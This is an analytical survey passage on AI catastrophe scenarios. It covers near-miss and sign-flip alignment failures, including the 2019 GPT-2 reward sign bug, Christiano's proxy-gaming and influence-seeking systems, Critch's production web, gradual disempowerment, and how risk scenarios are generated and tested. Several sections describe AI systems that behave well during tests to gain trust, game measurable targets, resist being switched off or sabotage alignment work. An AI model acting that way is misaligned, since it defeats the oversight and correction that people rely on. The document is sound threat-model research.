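Tomasik gives two examples. In "MisconfiguredMinds", people ask an AI to fill the reachable universe with happy creatures, but it builds their brains slightly wrong, so they live with severe mental illness. In "SignFlip", the AI has a perfect description of human values, but an error puts a minus sign in front of it, so the AI produces the worst world that people could describe. Tomasik regards SignFlip as a toy example that engineers could guard against with error-correcting memory and independent checks.

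Something similar can happen between people. In 2016, an aide to Hillary Clinton's campaign chairman, John Podesta, asked the campaign's IT staff about a suspicious email. The reply called it "legitimate" when the writer had meant to type "illegitimate", and hackers got into Podesta's account. Neither a correct answer nor gibberish would have done any harm.

In a simple model, let *c* be how close an AI's goal is to human values, from 0 for complete indifference to 1 for a perfect match. Suppose the number of minds it creates is proportional to *c*, and the share of them that suffer is 1 − *c*. Total suffering is then proportional to *c*(1 − *c*), which is zero at both ends and highest in the middle. For suffering to peak at almost correct goals, the number of minds has to rise steeply as *c* approaches 1, for example in proportion to *c*⁹.

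| Closeness (*c*) | Minds grow with *c* | Minds grow with *c*⁹ | Indifferent AI also runs many minds: (1 + *c*)(1 − *c*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.000003 | 0.94 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.001 | 0.75 |
| 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.019 | 0.44 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.039 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The units are arbitrary, so only the shape of each curve matters. In the last column, suffering falls with every step towards human values, with no peak near the right answer.

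That column represents the most serious objection, which Tomasik also raises. A paperclip maximiser would not avoid mind crime if simulated minds helped it plan, whereas the AI in MisconfiguredMinds might at least know enough about human values to avoid torture. Much of the argument therefore depends on a doubtful premise, that indifferent AIs create few suffering minds. The curve may not reach zero at the other end either, because an AI that shared most people's values might spread wildlife to other planets without doing much about predation and disease.

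A goal can also be close to the right one in its code or in the behavior it produces. A goal with the wrong sign differs from the right one by a single character of code, but the behavior it produces is as far from the right behavior as possible, so SignFlip has no natural place on the curve. The likelihood of a sign flip depends on how the system stores its goal, whereas the risk in MisconfiguredMinds depends on how well the system understands people. An AI whose values are spread across billions of learned parameters may have no single sign to reverse after training, though it could still misunderstand happiness.

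Tomasik uses SignFlip to show how a small chance of error could matter. Suppose the future will by default contain a millionth of the suffering that is possible. An AI that opposes suffering can then remove at most that millionth, while an AI with the sign reversed would create all the suffering that is possible. If the chance of a reversal is more than one in a million, giving the AI a concern for suffering does more harm than good on average. The calculation comes out the other way for happiness, because if little of it exists by default, an AI with the sign reversed has little to destroy. Tomasik calls the calculation simplistic and draws no firm conclusion from it. The default share of suffering and the chance of a reversal are both guesses, and an error of a factor of a thousand in either could reverse the answer.

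Research on aligning AI could replace harmless indifference to people with nearly right goals, which could cause the most suffering. For this reason, the Center on Long-Term Risk doubts that such research reliably reduces s-risks, although it also expects misaligned AIs to be more willing to start destructive conflicts. However, companies will try to make their AIs do what customers want whether or not anybody studies alignment, so goals that refer to people in some way seem likely. If so, stopping the research would leave developers poor at giving AIs the right goals without making the AIs indifferent. Tomasik thinks that people worried about near misses would do better to study how to avoid them than to try to change the total amount of alignment research.

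### The sign error of 2019

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes how a code change reversed the sign of the reward while OpenAI researchers were training GPT-2, an early language model, on human judgements of its writing. As a result, the model learned to write what people would rate worst.

The training score combined a reward, which predicted how much people would like the text, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. The penalty kept the text readable. The researchers explain that reversing the reward alone would usually produce incoherent text. But the same bug also reversed the sign of the penalty, so the model was trained to write natural language that would get negative ratings.

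OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) describes a model that soon wrote only sexually explicit text, however innocent the opening it had to continue. The instructions had told the people rating the text to give such material very low marks. The researchers were asleep during training and discovered the problem only after it had finished. The paper suggests that a device like Toyota's Andon cord, which lets workers stop the production line, could have allowed any of the raters to halt the run.

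This is good evidence that skilled people can make a sign error and not notice it for an entire training run. It also has the structure of a near miss. The output was so bad only because the rest of the system worked, and a more thoroughly broken model would have written gibberish.

The episode is much weaker evidence about astronomical suffering. A single case cannot show how often such errors escape notice. The output was the worst according to one set of rating instructions, which is far from the worst according to human values. The model could not resist correction, and anyone who read its output would have seen the fault. For the same thing to happen with a superintelligence, the error would have to remain until the system could prevent a repair, or appear only after that point. Center on Long-Term Risk itself calls the episode a "low-stakes case".

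### Leaving the worst outcomes out of the goal

Yudkowsky argues in *Separation from hyperexistential risk* that an AI's design should be far from any design that could produce a fate worse than death. A small change could turn an AI that contains an exact description of human values, V, into one that maximises −V. The description would also show blackmailers the most effective threat against the AI.

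Designers could give the AI a decoy as a safeguard, by telling it that the worst possible outcome is for a certain meaningless string of characters to appear on a piece of paper. If the sign of its goal is ever reversed, the AI will fill the universe with harmless bits of paper. Yudkowsky expects this to fail, because the AI would realise that the paper is a danger only because its own goal mentions it. It would then have a reason to leave the decoy out of any successor it built.

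Yudkowsky prefers to give an early, powerful AI limited tasks and never a full account of human values, especially of what people consider worse than death. People who label examples for it could mark death and every worse fate as "bad". Reversing the sign would then not direct the AI to anything worse than paperclips. OpenAI's instructions did the opposite on a small scale. They assigned the lowest marks to one kind of text, which gave the reversed reward a clear target.

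This advice conflicts with the obvious remedy for the four dystopias, which is to add the missing values to the objective. An AI that knows more about freedom, consciousness and pain is less likely to sedate or imprison people by mistake, but it also has more of the information it would need to make them suffer. Yudkowsky avoids the conflict by restricting what the AI may do, so that it can be safe without a full account of human values. People would then have to approve its significant effects on the world, so it would lose much of the speed and independence that would make such an AI attractive to build.

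## Loss of control through many systems with narrow targets

Restricting an AI to limited tasks is a safeguard when there is one powerful AI. But people could also lose control of their future by giving many limited tasks to separate systems that each do their task well. No single AI would need an open-ended goal like the paperclip maximiser's, and there might never be a moment of takeover.

### When measures stop tracking what people want

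Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, starts by distinguishing goals that are easy to measure from goals that are not. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many ways of persuading him and keep the ones that work. Helping Bob work out whether Alice would create the kind of society he wants can't rely on this trial and error, because no quick result shows whether the help was any good. Machine learning is trial and error on an enormous scale, so it will make measurable goals much easier to reach and help less with goals that are hard to measure.

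Companies, police forces and governments will therefore give their AI systems proxies, such as profit, reported crime and public approval. This works at first, but the systems later find methods that improve the proxies and nothing else. Suppose a city has 1,000 crimes a year and victims report half of them, so the police record 500. Policing that cuts crime by 10% lowers the record to 450. Making complaints so tedious that victims report only 30% of crimes lowers it by 28%, to 360, even if crime rises by 20%, to 1,200.

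Christiano expects the same thing to happen across society. Companies would end up profiting by manipulating customers and capturing regulators. Investors who tried to change this with their wealth would be surrounded by advisers who merely convinced them they were having an effect. Legislation would seem to help people partly by making real problems harder to see.

For a while, people would fix these problems by improving the measures and banning the worst methods. But as the systems grew more complicated, finding and fixing bad measures would become too hard for people. They would hand that job to AI systems too, and those systems would need a measurable target of their own. Handing over this job would turn a familiar kind of policy mistake into a loss of control. A city that can still survey victims can discover that its crime figures are wrong. Similarly, updating the objective in Zhuang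 and Hadfield-Menell's model helped only while the robot left people able to update it.

Everyone may never agree at any one point that things have gone wrong. People really would get richer for a time, and a country that slowed its adoption of AI would fall behind economically and militarily. Christiano calls this "going out with a whimper". Humanity might even spread to other stars, but present human values would be only one weak influence among many.

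There is some evidence that at least one narrow target, user approval, can diverge from what it is meant to measure. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for exchanges that could lead users to hold false beliefs, make moral judgements that weren't really their own, or act against their values. The most common severe risk, that of false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. A developer who trained a model only on such ratings would reward some behaviour that users might later regret. A few users did regret sending personal messages that Claude had written for them.

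The problem seemed to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025, though Sharma and colleagues can't rule out that the increase came from a change in who gives feedback. They mostly measured the potential for harm, and only to individuals. A person losing their own judgement in a conversation is very different from humanity losing control of its institutions.

### Systems that seek influence

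The other half of Christiano's essay concerns AI systems that seek influence for themselves. Training keeps whatever performs well, and such a system would perform well as long as doing so earned it more trust and responsibility. Training would therefore not remove it, and tests for good behaviour might not expose it, because behaving well during tests would be the best way to gain influence.

Christiano doesn't know how common influence-seeking systems would be. Influence is useful for many different goals, which is a reason to expect many such systems. But training changes a system gradually, and the system might settle on roughly the intended behaviour before it is sophisticated enough to benefit from seeking influence.

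These systems would be helpful until society could no longer recover from many of them failing together. The failure might begin during a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack. A few automated systems would go wrong and push others outside the conditions they were trained for, causing further failures. Christiano calls this "going out with a bang". The failure could also happen quietly, for example if military leaders gave an order and found that their automated forces ignored it.

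The failures described in the two halves of the essay may be hard to tell apart in practice. For example, an automated police force might resist being switched off to keep its crime figures low, or only to preserve itself.

### The production web

Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, tells a more concrete story about companies. Software firms develop an assistant that can do most of a manager's job. Companies that don't use it fall behind, so nearly all companies adopt it. The most automated ones begin to trade materials, construction, electricity and robot-made parts mainly with each other, until they form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside. The companies' workers leave with generous retirement packages.

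The companies sell people many goods at very low prices. This makes them hard to restrain, since the test in competition law is whether consumers are worse off, and consumers seem to be doing well. Regulators can't follow transactions that no longer use human currencies. By the time people are sure that the companies' aims conflict with human survival, they depend on the companies for basic needs and can't stop them. Production then gradually uses up farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

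Critch retells the story with engineers automated before managers, and again with banks that automate themselves instead of being bypassed. In the second version, governments demand detailed reports, but some countries relax the rules to attract business, and the rest have to follow or decline economically. The ending is the same each time. Critch compares this to a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, and it hardly matters who leads. Reforming or shutting down one company would likewise leave the competitive pressure in place, so Critch wants research on how to reduce that pressure.

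It isn't obvious why a company whose AI served its shareholders would help destroy the air they breathe. One possible answer is that every board would prefer to check its AI's decisions carefully, but checking takes time, and a board that insists on it loses business to one that doesn't. Each AI then follows its instructions, but the boards collectively get a result none of them wanted. This explains a loss of oversight quite well, but it is less convincing as an explanation of extinction, because the closer people came to running out of food or oxygen, the more reason their AIs would have to secure some, and the more every board would gain from an agreement.

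### Why institutions might stop serving people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, extend this kind of reasoning from companies to society as a whole. They think economies, cultures and states serve people reasonably well because people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and because these systems cannot run without people. Even a ruler who cares nothing for the population therefore has some reason to keep it healthy, educated and fairly content. AI could end this dependence on people, which is easy to overlook because nobody has ever lived without it.

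| | What people supply now | If their influence shrinks | If they lose it altogether |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | Work, and spending from wages | People live well on investments or state payments, but most activity serves AI operations | AI firms outbid people for land and energy, and necessities become unaffordable |
| Culture | The minds that create ideas and pass them on | Human art flourishes at the margins of a culture that AIs mostly produce | AIs spread ideas that harm people or manipulate them |
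| State | Taxes, soldiers, officials and consent | Elections continue, but AIs draft and apply the laws | The state treats people as a nuisance or a security risk |

Workers receive about 60% of US national output, and consumer spending accounts for about 70% of it. If AI did the work, wages would stop, and companies would have less reason to make what people want. The change could accelerate, since few people will spend years training for a job they expect a machine to take.

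The argument about culture is less familiar. An ideology that ruined its followers has usually died out with them, which limited how harmful a successful one could be. That limit disappears if AIs can invent ideas and pass them on. Kulveit and colleagues give the small example of Sydney, a volatile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes took on in 2023. Users and newspapers wrote about Sydney, their writing became training data, and models from other companies can now adopt the same personality after a few lines of prompting.

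The paper's main comparison for the state is with rentier states, which are funded by oil or similar income and so depend less on their citizens. AI could have a similar effect. Suppose a government taxes wages at 40% and income from capital at 20%.

| Wages as a share of income | Tax per 100 of income | Share of tax from wages |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 32 | 75% |
| 30% | 26 | 46% |
| 0% | 20 | 0% |

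If the economy triples while wages fall to nothing, the government collects nearly twice as much revenue as before, none of it from workers. Automating the police and army would also remove an older check on governments, the ability of human police and soldiers to refuse to fire on a crowd.

A healthy institution may not be able to rescue a failing one. Kulveit and colleagues argue, for instance, that if the state taxed AI companies to pay everyone an income, people would depend on a state that no longer needed them. Companies could also use their growing wealth to shape laws and public opinion, as the tobacco industry did for decades.

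This can happen even if no AI seeks power or disobeys its owner. The loss of control must be permanent, though, and Sienicki and Sienicki stress that dependence on AI need not cause a permanent loss.

### Speed, numbers and warning signs

These scenarios differ in how fast AI improves, how many systems are involved, and how much warning people get.

| Scenario | Speed | AIs | Warning signs |
|---|---|---|---|
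| A single superintelligence | Sudden | One | Little time for any to appear |
| Measurable targets | Gradual | Many | Weak, because the measures keep improving |
| Influence-seeking | Gradual, then a sudden breakdown | Many | Some early failures, then good behaviour until it is too late |
| Production web | Gradual | Many | Cheap goods hide the problem until shortages appear |
| Gradual disempowerment | Gradual | Many | Falling wages and participation, which growth may disguise |

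Speed and number can vary separately. Many AIs might become superintelligent within months, or a single one might slowly pull ahead of its rivals.

A better measure is not always safer. AI systems with a crude target, such as total output, would probably cause obvious damage while people could still respond. Systems that had to keep people healthy, rich and satisfied according to the measurements would cause fewer accidents, and so might gain much more control before anyone objected. Christiano warns that fixing every small failure promptly could also delay a response, because people may never see the medium-sized failure that would have persuaded them to make expensive changes.

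In 2021, Alexis Carlier, Sam Clarke and Jonas Schuett asked leading researchers in AI safety and governance to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and estimate how likely various scenarios were to have been responsible. On average, the researchers gave 18% to Christiano's scenario of measurable targets, 16% to influence-seeking systems and 16% to a single superintelligence. War and misuse together received 26%, and everything else received 25% (the total is 101% because of rounding). Specialists at the time had no clear favourite. Because the estimates assume a catastrophe, they don't measure how likely one is, and the respondents had not seen today's AI agents.

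### Whether people could correct the drift

Societies already have ways of dealing with bad measures. Rivals can expose a company that cheats its customers, courts can punish it, and voters can remove a government that fakes its crime figures. Lawyers have also made this point in reply to *Gradual Disempowerment*. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a kind of corporation for AI agents, regards politics as the main protection against forms of disempowerment that its scheme would not prevent.

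*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (Davidson, 2025) makes the most detailed case against the argument. Even if wages disappeared, humans would by default still own the machines. They could have AIs invest for them, and governments could tax any income the AIs earned and give it to people. Because the process is slow, people could also use AI to study it as it happened. Davidson grants that most people might lose their influence, but thinks it would pass to a small number of owners and officials. It is hard to see how a few dozen people with honest, superhuman advisers would drift into losing everything. Davidson guesses that all humans losing power while AI is technically aligned is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

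The difference between these outcomes may be little comfort to someone outside the small group. Ownership also protects people less than it seems to, because property rights depend on a state enforcing them. Someone who loses all their savings and has no prospect of a wage cannot rebuild them as a worker could. Formal authority can also outlast real power. British officials still collect taxes in the king's name, though the king stopped setting those taxes long ago. The example is limited, because it took a civil war and a revolution to reduce the monarchy's power, and the kings knew they were losing it.

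The danger depends largely on whom the AIs serve. If a government's AIs obey whoever is in office, the danger is dictatorship, an extreme form of the concentrated power that Davidson expects. If they serve the institution, its leaders may end up approving decisions they can't follow. Davidson finds the argument most distinctive for AIs that don't seek power but are still somewhat untruthful or careless about people's interests. This state may not last, because people would set millions of such AIs to work on aligning AI, and the AIs would either make progress or sabotage the work.

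Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse. In these scenarios, the public watches its own decline, whereas new technology has often provoked organised resistance, from the Luddites who broke machines in 1811 and 1812 to the Hollywood writers who went on strike over AI in 2023. The workers AI threatens are often highly skilled, so they may organise better than the Luddites did. Jedlička also doubts that the European Union, China and the United States would all follow the same path, given how differently they regulate AI.

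This is a good reason to expect conflict and to distrust any prediction that disempowerment will proceed smoothly, but it is a weaker reason to expect people to win. Jedlička accepts that the Luddites' direct impact was often short-lived. The writers had leverage because studios needed scripts, and AI might remove that kind of leverage. Resistance therefore has the best chance if it starts early, while employers and governments still need the people who resist.

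*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes one way of missing that chance. Governments devote their money and experts to visible crises, which leaves little for slow problems. Each crisis makes human deliberation look too slow, so governments delegate more to AI, and officials lose the skills they would need to take decisions back. In Sahoo's simulation, human capacity falls past the point of recovery in 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 with safeguards such as a right to contest AI decisions. These estimates depend on how quickly the model assumes skills decay, and Jedlička's criticism applies here too, since the mechanisms all reinforce one another. Sahoo's remedies are more practical than the estimates. They are to protect budgets for long-term work and to require people to make some important decisions themselves, partly to stay in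 practice.

### Wages, taxes and leverage

People's ability to keep their leverage depends partly on whether their work stays valuable. In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), labour's share of income dips as AI spreads, then recovers to between about 40% and 67%, depending on how many new tasks appear for people. A lasting fall is therefore not inevitable in the model. But the model reserves some new tasks for people, so it can't show whether AI will be able to do those too, as Kulveit and colleagues expect.

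*AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (Bastani, Graetz and colleagues, 2026) models a much smaller change in the European Union, where governments tax labour more heavily than capital. In the model, machines take over a further 5% of tasks in the private sector and 2.5% in public services, and the economy grows by about 12%. If public services grow as much as people want them to, by 11.3%, government deficits rise by nearly one percentage point of output. Services could grow by 7.3% without adding to the deficit. If governments don't expand services, deficits shrink by 1.5 points.

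Bastani and colleagues do not predict which of these options governments will choose, and citizens' leverage would matter in that choice. A government that needs its voters has a reason to fund the larger increase. The obvious way to do so is to tax capital more, which would also make the government less dependent on workers.

*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) proposes taxing the use of AI before governments lose the incentive to look after their citizens. Its account of rentier states is too bleak, since it describes most citizens of Saudi Arabia and Oman as living in abject poverty. Those governments spend heavily on their citizens while giving them little say, which is closer to what Kulveit and colleagues fear. Norway also has a lot of oil, but it was an established democracy before finding it and has remained one. The comparison supports acting early, but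 an AI tax would secure only the revenue. Citizens would still need some way to make the government spend that money on them once it no longer needed their work.

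## How the scenarios are generated and checked

Writers on AI risk use at least six methods to produce scenarios, and each makes some outcomes easy to think of and others easy to miss. Bostrom developed the paperclip maximiser by starting from a goal and working out where it would lead, while Critch developed the production web by following companies one decision at a time.

### Thought experiments

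The simplest method is to choose a goal, remove whatever would normally stop a system from pursuing it, and ask which result would score highest. *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI agents at work, gives a small example in which a quality-control agent that maximises its detection score might classify every item as defective, which would halt production. A factory manager would probably notice within hours. If the agent could also keep the manager from interfering, the example would begin to resemble an entry in one of the catalogues.

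Thought experiments are useful for finding flaws in a goal, because one high-scoring outcome that nobody wants is enough to show that the goal is misspecified. They don't show how likely a system is to have that goal or to escape the usual constraints. The only way to check them is for other people to look for mistakes in the reasoning, as Hibbard and Loosemore did.

In 2006, Yudkowsky described a common mistake in reasoning about powerful AI, which he called the giant cheesecake fallacy. Someone notices that a superintelligence could bake cheesecakes the size of cities, and concludes that the future will be full of giant cheesecakes. According to LessWrong Wiki's *Giant cheesecake fallacy*, such an argument "leaps directly from capability to actuality" without considering motive. The fallacy can support fear or hope, but an AI that could wipe out humanity or cure diseases would not necessarily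 do so.

The paperclip story avoids the fallacy because Bostrom assumes the motive. But a reader who takes the story as evidence that a capable AI would have such a motive makes much the same mistake. Instrumental convergence could supply part of the missing argument, but Thorstad and Tarsney show that a prediction would need much more.

### Grids

Another method is to choose two variables, draw a grid, and try to think of a scenario for every cell. Turchin and Denkenberger's grid of AI power against source of agency is a large example. The variables in the small grid below are whether people notice a problem and whether they could still correct it.

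| | People could correct it | People could not correct it |
|---|---|---|
| People notice | Engineers find that the electricity agent has loosened the safety thresholds | Companies use up the oxygen after people have come to depend on them |
| People do not notice | A city's crime figures fall because victims stop reporting crimes | An AI has sedated everyone, and they feel content |

Most takeover stories fall in the right-hand column. The case of the crime figures is the least dramatic of the four and probably the easiest to leave out of a catalogue, yet better monitoring would help there more than anywhere else. A grid is useful mainly because it draws attention to cases like this.

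A grid can only reveal gaps along the variables someone chose. This one doesn't distinguish an AI with a bad objective from an AI that obeys a malicious owner. It also gives every cell the same amount of space, although one case may be a thousand times more likely than another. A writer trying to fill every cell may also include far-fetched scenarios.

One way to check a set of categories is to compare it with others. La Malfa and colleagues compared their 15 categories of workplace risk with ten existing classifications. Nine of the ten fully covered discrimination by AI agents, but none fully covered operational or strategic failures. Such comparisons can reveal risks that some lists omit, but not risks missing from all of them.

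### Fault trees

Engineers use fault trees to study accidents in complicated systems such as nuclear power plants. They put the accident at the top and work backwards through the events that could cause it. Events joined by an AND gate must all happen, while any one of the events joined by an OR gate is enough.

Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew a tree for a global catastrophe caused by a superintelligence. They assume that people first build a "seed AI", which improves itself until it is superintelligent. The catastrophe then requires all six of these conditions:

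1. It is possible for an AI to become superintelligent by improving itself.
2. People build a seed AI.
3. Containment fails, so the superintelligence gains a decisive advantage over humanity.
4. People fail to make its goals safe.
5. It does not make its own goals safe.
6. Nothing deters it from acting on them.

Lower down, the tree has six routes to a seed AI. One is to emulate a whole human brain, which requires scanning the brain, translating the scan into digital form and running the result. Several branches include a box marked "other" for anything Barrett and Baum had not thought of. They also mark places where people could intervene, for example through review boards that stop risky projects.

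The fault tree includes no probabilities, and two of its gates are left undecided, labelled "AND/OR?". One of these gates covers four kinds of safety measure that developers could build into a seed AI: safe goals, stable goals, openness to later training, and anything else that might help. If one working measure is enough to keep the AI safe, disaster requires all four to fail (an AND gate). If the AI needs all four, a single failure is enough to cause disaster (an OR gate). Suppose each measure independently has a 50% chance of failing. The chance of overall failure is then 6% with an AND gate and 94% with an OR gate, so the choice of gate matters far more than a moderate error in the 50%.

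The description of containment is similarly ambiguous, apparently by accident. Barrett and Baum write that containment fails if limits on self-improvement fail *or* if people can't contain the resulting superintelligence, but their next sentence implies that both have to happen. If each safeguard independently has a 30% chance of failing, the chance that containment fails is 51% under the "or" reading and 9% under the "and" reading. Few readers would notice this difference in a story, so there is good reason to draw the tree.

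A fault tree includes only what leads to its top event. Barrett and Baum assume, without endorsing the view, that losing control to a superintelligence is not a catastrophe in itself. Their tree therefore excludes a future in which people are permanently disempowered but safe and well. It also excludes gradual loss of control to many ordinary systems, since that can happen without anyone building a seed AI. They admit that the model is wrong, as all models are, and expect to revise it.

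### Surveys and workshops

Surveys can produce probabilities quickly. For example, Carlier, Clarke and Schuett asked researchers which scenarios would be the cause if a catastrophe occurred. But respondents have often read the same essays, so agreement among 50 of them is weaker evidence than 50 independent judgements would be. Averages can also hide disagreement. If half the respondents answer 1% and the other half 59%, the average is 30%, even though no respondent believes that figure.

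Some scenarios are generated in workshops. Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026), in *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*, ran ten workshops with 54 participants, some of whom had help from a language model. One method they used was the futures wheel. A team writes a trend in the middle of a board, surrounds it with its direct consequences, and then adds the consequences of those, until there are three rings. The team adds a consequence only if everyone agrees it is plausible.

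The agreement rule keeps out nonsense, but it would also keep out a correct idea that most of the team found absurd. This is a drawback when the subject is superintelligence, because correct predictions about it may sound ridiculous.

Govers and colleagues had five people with experience in law or AI engineering rate the quality of each idea on scales such as plausibility, severity and novelty. For a chatbot companion, teams with AI help listed 96 risks and teams without it listed 80, and the raters found the AI-assisted teams' risks somewhat more plausible (3.86 against 3.56 out of 5). For a system that helps allocate kidneys for transplant, AI help made little difference to quality. The risks people thought of themselves were more often about society and the long term, while the AI mostly suggested ways a model might malfunction. A team that relied heavily on AI help might therefore be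 less likely to think of a risk like gradual disempowerment. One participant noticed that people became less critical of the tool's suggestions when time was short.

### Dated stories and war games

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote a detailed scenario for the next few years, with dates and numbers. They started in the present and kept asking what would happen next until they reached an ending. Then they discarded the result and did it again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

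The story has two endings. The authors first wrote the "race" ending, in which companies press on and AIs take over and kill nearly everyone. They say they weren't trying to reach any particular ending. They then added a "slowdown" branch from roughly the same premises because they also wanted to depict a more hopeful outcome. Since they deliberately sought a good result the second time, the inclusion of both endings doesn't imply that they are equally likely.

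The authors recommend neither ending. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a later scenario in which the same team recommends an international deal and a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China.

A dated story has to specify details that a two-sentence catalogue entry can leave out, such as which company is ahead, by how much, and who finds out when something goes wrong. Each added detail makes the story easier to imagine but less likely to come true exactly as written. The title of AI 2027 also caused some confusion. In November 2025, the authors added a note explaining that 2027 had been their most likely single year for artificial general intelligence, while their median dates were somewhat later. A year with a probability of only 15% can be the most likely one if every other year has a lower probability.

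In a war game, the players' decisions help shape the scenario. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise by the research organisation RAND in which participants played senior US national security officials and had to recommend a response to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Players may make choices that a lone writer would never have considered, and they may discover that a plan doesn't work. However, the organisers decide how the game begins, so a game about rogue AI can't show how likely AI is to go rogue. RAND ran this game four times, too few to estimate how often real officials would make a particular choice.

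### Scenarios written by language models

Language models can produce many more scenarios. La Malfa and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, descriptions of 2,078 tasks from a US government database of occupations. They prompted it to consider the technology, the people working with it, and the wider effects on organisations and society, and allowed it up to five scenarios per task. The model produced 8,356 scenarios, about four per task, and labelled each by severity and by whether the AI assisted a worker or replaced one.

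To check quality, 45 workers from ten occupations each rated ten scenarios about their own job. A Google model rated the whole collection.

| Quality (out of 5) | Workers | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | 4.03 | 4.81 |
| Connected to the task | 3.94 | 4.60 |
| Original | 2.96 | 1.80 |
| Rare | 3.00 | 1.28 |

The researchers take these scores as a sign that the scenarios are well grounded. The low originality scores are less encouraging, because a catalogue is most useful when it includes scenarios its readers had not thought of.

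The checks are also weaker than they appear. Workers in the same occupation rated the same ten scenarios, so the 450 ratings cover only about 100 different scenarios, just over 1% of the collection. The researchers tested the AI judge by having another model rate 370 scenarios again, and the two models agreed in 98.9% of cases on whether a scenario was plausible, implausible or in between. But two judges who each rated a random 99% of scenarios as plausible would agree about 98% of the time.

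Real events provided a better test of the generated scenarios. La Malfa and colleagues added 222 recorded workplace incidents and 11 failures from an experiment with AI agents to the 8,356 generated scenarios, then sorted everything into categories. None of the generated scenarios fell under "geopolitical and security risks", a category that exists only because of the recorded incidents. Only 34 concerned the functioning of society, which the researchers attribute to starting from individual job tasks. They warn that the numbers don't measure how often anything happens in real workplaces.

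Another approach is to generate scenarios and then filter them. Kumarage and colleagues used it to write the 1,052 scenarios for their tests of risky behaviour. The AI agent that writes each scenario never sees the earlier ones, because examples might tempt it to produce small variations on them. Another agent then checks the draft against six criteria:

- It tests the intended risk.
- It has all the required parts.
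- It is realistic.
- It requires real reasoning.
- It contains a clear decision.
- It differs enough from the scenarios already accepted.

If a draft fails, an agent revises it in response to specific criticisms.

For the last criterion, the system compares the meaning of each draft with earlier scenarios and looks for recurring plots in which the monitoring is offline, a superior orders something unethical, or nobody will ever find out. A story set in a hospital and one set in a bank can share a plot despite having few words in common. The same check would be useful for catalogues written by people, which often repeat the plot of an AI that behaves well until it is strong enough to win.

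The drafts are not independent, even though the writing agent doesn't see earlier scenarios. The same model writes every draft, starting from two or three hand-made examples for each combination of risk and scenario type. That model was also one of the three AI judges that rated the results. Two human experts rated a sample of 70 and gave lower average scores on every measure. The experts' average for how well the scenarios created an opportunity for risky behaviour was 2.34 out of 3, compared with 2.92 from the AI judges. La Malfa and colleagues chose a judge from a different company because models tend to favour their own writing.

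### Likely steps and unlikely routes

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) argues that building scenarios and estimating probabilities should go together. Scenarios make clear what the probabilities refer to, and people need the probabilities to decide which scenarios deserve money and attention. Two simple calculations show how badly a reader can misjudge scenarios by considering only their plausibility.

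Suppose a story has six steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening if all the earlier ones have happened. The probability of the whole story is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 26%.

Every step is likely, so the story reads convincingly from start to finish, but it will probably not come true.

Now suppose there are five independent routes to the same disaster, each with a probability of 5%. A reader who considers them one at a time may dismiss them all. But the probability that at least one happens is

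1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23%.

The convincing story and the five unconvincing ones therefore make the disaster about equally likely. Readers of one detailed scenario risk the first error, and readers who reject a catalogue's entries one by one risk the second.

Both results depend on how the events are related. The table shows what is possible if a reader knows only the overall probability of each event.

| | If independent | Lowest possible | Highest possible |
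|---|---|---|---|
| All six steps, each with a probability of 80% | 26% | 0% | 80% |
| At least one of five routes, each with a probability of 5% | 23% | 5% | 25% |

If one cause, such as careless developers, makes either all six steps happen or none of them, the whole story has an 80% chance of happening. If the five routes always occur together, the total stays at 5%. In a chain of steps, this dependence can be handled by estimating how likely each step is given the earlier ones, as in the first calculation. Touzet and colleagues find that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to leave out such dependencies.

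The estimated probability also depends on how writers divide a scenario into steps and routes. If a critic splits one 80% step into three and gives each of them 80%, the probability falls to 51%, although the scenario is the same. An advocate can raise the estimate by listing three versions of one route as though they were independent. Both mistakes are easy to make with Barrett and Baum's tree, which has six conditions that must all hold and six routes to a seed AI. If each route independently had a 20% chance, the probability of at least one would be 74%.

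### Vivid cases, shared assumptions and missing base rates

Adding detail to a story can make it seem more likely when it should make it seem less likely. In 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters to estimate the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two countries would suspend relations. The second group gave higher probabilities, even though two events together can't be more likely than either one alone. The invasion provided a reason for the break, which made it easier to picture.

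The paperclip maximiser probably benefits from the same effect. It is easy to remember and retell, whereas a slow decline in the share of tax that comes from wages is neither. Readers may therefore overestimate how likely sudden takeovers are compared with gradual ones, and writers looking for new scenarios may produce more variations on the memorable ones.

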